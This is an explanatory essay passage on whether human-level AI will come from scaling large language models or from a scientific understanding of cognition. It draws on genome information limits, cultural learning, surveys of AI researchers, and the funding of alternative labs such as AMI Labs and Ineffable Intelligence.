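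The potential saving in computation is large. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes Cotra's lifetime anchor, the computation one brain performs while it matures. At her figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 32 years. Evolution used 10¹⁷ times as much computation, and the largest training runs have used about 500 times as much. The structure that people are born with may be one reason they can learn with so little computation.

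The usual reply is that the genome is too small to contain a detailed design for a brain. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so holds two bits, for a total of about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. An adult brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections. Identifying one of its 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so a list of where every connection leads would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, nearly 600,000 times the size of the genome. For the roundworm *C. elegans*, a list of roughly 7,000 connections among 302 neurons would take only about 58,000 bits, which would easily fit in the worm's genome.

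The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that the human genome must contain rules for growing and wiring a brain, rather than a list of connections. This rules out much detailed inborn knowledge, but short rules can still produce a lot of structure. For example, a rule that repeats the same small circuit across the whole visual field takes little more space than a description of one circuit. The genome's 775 megabytes is also far more than engineers need for the code that defines and trains an LLM. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, but it still has room for a learning algorithm, a set of drives and many specialised mechanisms.

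Researchers disagree about how much of human cognition evolution built in and how much people learn within their lifetimes. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares evolution to the outer algorithm that trains a game-playing network, and the brain to the inner algorithm that plays the game. In a forum discussion started by CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes says that evolution mostly produced an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. He contrasts this with the views of the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who give such learning a smaller role.

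The understanding route looks easier if Byrnes is right, since scientists would mainly have to identify one learning system and its rewards. If the others are right, scientists may have to explain many mechanisms. Either way, the small size of the genome helps, because it means the instructions that start a brain growing have a short description, even if the wiring of an adult brain does not. Those instructions are hard to read, though, because they work only inside a living cell, through chemical processes that biologists don't fully understand.

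### Accumulated culture

Genes may not explain most of what people can do. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people succeed mainly because they copy one another, so useful practices accumulate over generations. Some communities in the Amazon grate, wash and boil bitter cassava, then leave part of it for two days before baking it. This removes most of the cyanide. People can follow the procedure, and earlier generations could develop it, without knowing about the poison or why each step matters. Technology can therefore also improve by selection without anyone understanding it.

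*Limits to Learning* takes this idea much further, claiming that individual humans are little or no more intelligent than individual chimpanzees. On this view, people do cleverer things because they are born to imitate and have inherited a huge stock of ideas worth imitating. The Romans, for example, managed for centuries without a symbol for zero. Arctic explorers with normal human brains starved in places where the Inuit lived comfortably, because the explorers hadn't learned how to hunt or build shelters there.

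Experiments support part of this. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a large set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged about two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees at problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from a demonstration. The claim about equal intelligence still seems too strong. Several families have raised chimpanzees almost like children, but the animals never acquired anything close to human language or knowledge, so access to culture isn't enough without a brain that can absorb it. Whatever gives people that ability is a product of selection, and explaining it would be one of the most valuable things cognitive science could do.

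The cultural account also weakens Yudkowsky's comparison between one person and six chimpanzees. If the person's advantage comes largely from inherited knowledge, it is poor evidence that a slightly better brain design would put a machine equally far ahead of people. LLMs have already absorbed much of that knowledge from text. *Limits to Learning* argues that to go beyond it, they will have to make discoveries as people do, through repeated failures in the real world. AlphaGo Zero could avoid this by playing simulated games against itself, but no such simulator exists for most of the world.

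This plausibly limits how fast machines could advance, but it is a weaker limit on how far they could eventually go. AI systems can copy what any one of them learns, so a large group could accumulate its own culture much faster than people have, at least in fields where experiments are quick.

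## What researchers expect and what they fund

People who survey AI researchers usually ask when machines will match humans, and only occasionally ask how. An early exception was a survey at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years since the summer project proposed by McCarthy and colleagues. The organisers asked when scientists would understand the brain's basic mental steps well enough to simulate human thought. Of the 89 people who answered, 6% thought scientists already did, 44% expected it within 50 years, 29% thought it would take 100 years or more, and 21% said never.

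Müller and Bostrom (2016) published those answers in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, along with their own survey from 2012 and 2013. They asked which approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience each got 42%, neural networks 40%, faster hardware 37%, large datasets 36% and evolutionary methods 29%.

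Only 170 of about 550 invited people replied, and roughly two thirds of those had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to run. But their choices were much like those of the most-cited AI researchers, except on copying a whole brain into software. The ranking was a poor guide in 2013 to where the next decade's progress would come from. The strongest systems of 2026 rely mainly on neural networks, hardware and data, which ranked fourth to sixth. That doesn't prove the respondents wrong, because nobody has yet built a machine that everyone accepts as meeting the description.

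### Language researchers before ChatGPT

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked more precise questions in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems to work with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about five months before ChatGPT appeared. The results cover 327 people, about 5% of those who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Most worked at universities, and 58% were in the United States. The table paraphrases four of the survey's statements and gives the share of people who agreed at least weakly, excluding those who took no side.

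| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| With the computing power and data that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of established techniques will be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP | 17% |
| Solving some important problems will require explicit representations of language structure grounded in linguistic theory, such as word senses or syntax | 50% |
| Solving some important problems will require strong inductive biases designed by experts, such as universal grammar, symbolic systems or mechanisms inspired by cognition | 51% |
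| At least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 is likely to take clear inspiration from specific, non-trivial results of the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science | 61% |

The wording made it easier to doubt scaling than to believe in it. The first statement is about *any* important problem and the next two are about *some*, so a single problem that scaling can't solve could make the first false and the others true. If 83% disagreed with the first statement and half disagreed with the second, at least a third must have thought that scaling would fall short but that linguistic structure wasn't what was missing.

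The language researchers surveyed in 2022 also guessed how their colleagues would answer. On average they expected 47% to say that scaling would be enough, nearly three times the share who actually did, and they underestimated support for the other three statements.

Scaling has since done better than most respondents expected, but the first statement remains unsettled. It covers the rest of the century, and it's unclear whether the reinforcement learning that companies later added counts as an "established" technique of 2022. If it doesn't, the sceptics may have been right about the statement as worded while still underestimating the companies that kept building bigger models. The claim about linguistic structure has held up less well. LLMs now translate, summarise, answer questions and hold conversations without the explicit representations that half the respondents thought some problems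 would require. A defender can still argue that a problem requiring them hasn't come up yet.

The prediction about 2030 has four years left. It surprised Michael and colleagues, who thought the most-cited systems of 2022 had taken little from cognitive science beyond rough ideas of neurons, attention and tokens, all more than 50 years old. That is still broadly true of the leading models. Reinforcement learning might count as an exception on a generous reading, since Rescorla and Wagner published their theory of animal learning in 1972, exactly 50 years before the survey.

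The best forecast may have come from a separate question about the source of the most influential advances of the next ten years. The most popular answer, with 33%, was better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks, ahead of more hardware and data. Giving models problems with checkable answers, instead of only text to predict, fits the top answer well, although companies have also used enormous amounts of hardware to do it.

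### Whether scaling current methods would be enough

The most widely quoted survey on scaling comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey was conducted for a report on the future of the field, written by a panel of 24 researchers, and 475 people from the society's wider community responded. According to AAAI (2025), 67% of them worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and 53% were in North America.

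The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions on. Only about 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI. People who care most about a topic are more likely to choose it, so the answers may not represent even the AAAI community.

It is also unclear what respondents meant by scaling. The phrase "current AI approaches" covers more than LLMs, but Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun's view that scaling up LLMs won't lead to human-level AI. Some respondents may have imagined the same models with more text and more chips, while others may have included reinforcement learning, tools and other likely additions. Genewein and colleagues think that reaching human-level AGI will require some developments of the current methods, but not necessarily a completely new approach. Someone with that view could answer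 "unlikely" and still expect the scaling route to succeed.

The survey is also old for the field. AAAI published it in March 2025, before GPT-5 and the latest results on long software tasks, research mathematics and unfamiliar games. The panel had named long-term planning, continual learning, human-like memory for events and causal reasoning as weaknesses. Models can now complete far longer tasks, which weakens the doubt about planning, but developers still usually freeze their weights after training, so the doubt about continual learning still applies. No large survey seems to have repeated the question in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations came closest with a survey of 350 experts, 64% of whom thought poorer countries would get meaningful benefits only if developers moved away from models that need enormous amounts of data, energy and computation. That result doesn't show whether the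 experts think such models can reach AGI.

Researchers can doubt scaling without supporting the attempt to build superintelligence from a scientific understanding of language and cognition. Francesca Rossi, who chaired the AAAI panel, says in IBM's *Beyond big models* that models must "truly understand, not just predict". She means that the machine must understand, which its makers might achieve without knowing how they did it.

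Of the AAAI respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought human-level reasoning would require AI techniques that were at least half symbolic. But nobody has said how to measure the symbolic share of a system. An LLM that writes and runs a program might be 1% symbolic if measured by computation and 90% if measured by the steps that produced the answer. Symbolic methods also don't have to come from studying people. AAAI notes that researchers developed much of formal reasoning to make up for human weaknesses.

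Among those who answered the questions on embodied AI, 80% thought ideas from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy would help, and 35% called artificial evolution promising. Nobody asked them whether a complete theory of the mind would be enough to build a mind.

### Three companies that are trying something else

The Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes three companies started by researchers, each with a different idea of what LLMs lack. The founders are staking their careers and investors' money on these ideas.

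LeCun left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, and started AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion and has no plans yet to earn revenue. Its approach builds on his Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A model that generates video has to predict every pixel, including the movement of leaves that nobody cares about. JEPA instead compresses each scene into a more abstract description and predicts only that. In simplified form, training reduces

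‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²,

where x is the scene now, a is an action, y is the scene afterwards, E is the network that compresses a scene, and P is the network that predicts the result. The whole expression measures how far the predicted description is from the actual one. (The network could cheat by giving every scene the same description, so its designers have to prevent that.) A robot could then compare possible actions by their predicted results before it moves.

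The best evidence so far comes from Meta, not AMI Labs. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects on command even though it hadn't seen those particular objects before. That is useful, but much simpler than planning a product launch, the kind of abstract task that supporters hope world models will eventually handle. LeCun's approach starts from a theory of cognition, that people predict the world in abstract terms and plan with those predictions. The network has to learn everything else from data. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, so this alternative to scaling LLMs may also need a great deal of scaling.

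David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning and worked on AlphaZero, has raised more than $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence. He wants superintelligence to emerge from a system that learns entirely from its own experience, without imitating human data. The company has no product, so the main evidence for this approach is still AlphaZero's success at board games. Silver hopes the same way of learning could work in almost any field, although what AlphaZero learned about chess would not help it predict how a protein folds. The method draws partly on the psychology of reward, but it needs no theory of how people talk or reason. If it produced superintelligence, that would be strong evidence that neither such a theory nor human writing is necessary.

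Unreasonable Labs is the closest of the three to the understanding route, and it has raised only $13.5 million. Yuan Cao, its co-founder and another former DeepMind scientist, compares an LLM to a net that always has some holes, however densely its makers weave it. He thinks people keep revising a network of concepts in their minds, and that they invented ideas such as number and entropy this way. So he wants to join an LLM to a symbolic procedure that can change its concepts after training. His approach relies on both a theory of cognition and a large trained network.

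In the company's first demonstration, an engineer asked for a strong, flexible and light sheet, and the system proposed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and editor each gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got designs they thought looked similar, though neither is an engineer. Scientists had also published papers on such lattices for decades. The demonstration therefore doesn't show that Cao's system can form concepts that an ordinary LLM can't.

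Human cognition may also be the wrong thing to copy. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, told Transformer that people may be better only at learning what matters in human life, not at learning in general. Human instincts about faces and social situations would be little help to a machine that studies proteins.

### Spending on each route

The three companies have raised just over $2 billion between them. Two other start-ups that build world models, World Labs and Odyssey, recently raised $1 billion and $310 million. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, or roughly $2 billion a day. The sums raised for the alternatives add up to less than two days of the four companies' planned spending.

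This comparison exaggerates the difference. Much of the $725 billion pays for ordinary cloud services, and the same data centres could train a world model or run an evolutionary search. The large companies also fund alternatives. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft work on world models, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says about half of its effort goes into scaling and half into innovation (quoted in *AGI, ASI, A*I*).

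Hassabis's spending matches his stated beliefs. He thinks existing techniques might reach AGI with some further innovation, but sees a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. He has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, but his estimate doesn't imply that any missing ideas would come from studying minds rather than from mathematics or experiments on networks. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a real change of paradigm might involve, for example, reinforcement learning from the start or explicit world models. Silver and LeCun are pursuing similar ideas.

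TechSpot reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the AAAI panel, criticised companies for investing vast sums in scaling without a comparable effort to understand what was going on.

### How much weight opinion and money deserve

Small changes in wording can shift experts' answers by decades. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two descriptions differ, but it's hard to see why the dates should be 69 years apart. Forecasters have also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked, though the evidence for this pattern is limited. Since AGI doesn't exist yet, no one has a track record of correctly predicting when it will arrive.

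Researchers' interests and prior beliefs also affect what they expect. In the 2022 survey, 85% of academics but 68% of people in industry wanted NLP to make more use of insights from other sciences. Academics can't afford the largest models, so they have a reason to hope that something other than scale will matter, while people at AI companies have a reason to hope that scale will be enough. Respondents who thought a model trained only on text could understand language were also less likely to think linguistic structure was necessary. This fits Oldenburg and colleagues' argument that researchers' assumptions about intelligence affect how they interpret the same results. A majority in such a survey shows that researchers take a doubt seriously, but it is weak evidence that the doubt is correct.

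Sarma and colleagues treat investment as a real signal because investors lose money if they are wrong. But investors can back an idea without thinking it will probably work. If success would be worth $100 billion, a $1 billion bet pays off on average as long as the chance of success is above 1%. The investors who put a billion dollars into AMI Labs could therefore have done so while thinking that LeCun is probably wrong. Companies that build data centres for LLMs can also profit from useful products that never come close to superintelligence.

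Spending can also help make a prediction come true, because a method that gets hundreds of times as much money will usually produce more results. Private funding is especially poor evidence about the understanding route, because investors would have little reason to pay for a theory of how people think even if they were sure it would work. Any competitor could use the theory once it was published, whereas a company can own a trained network and charge people to use it.
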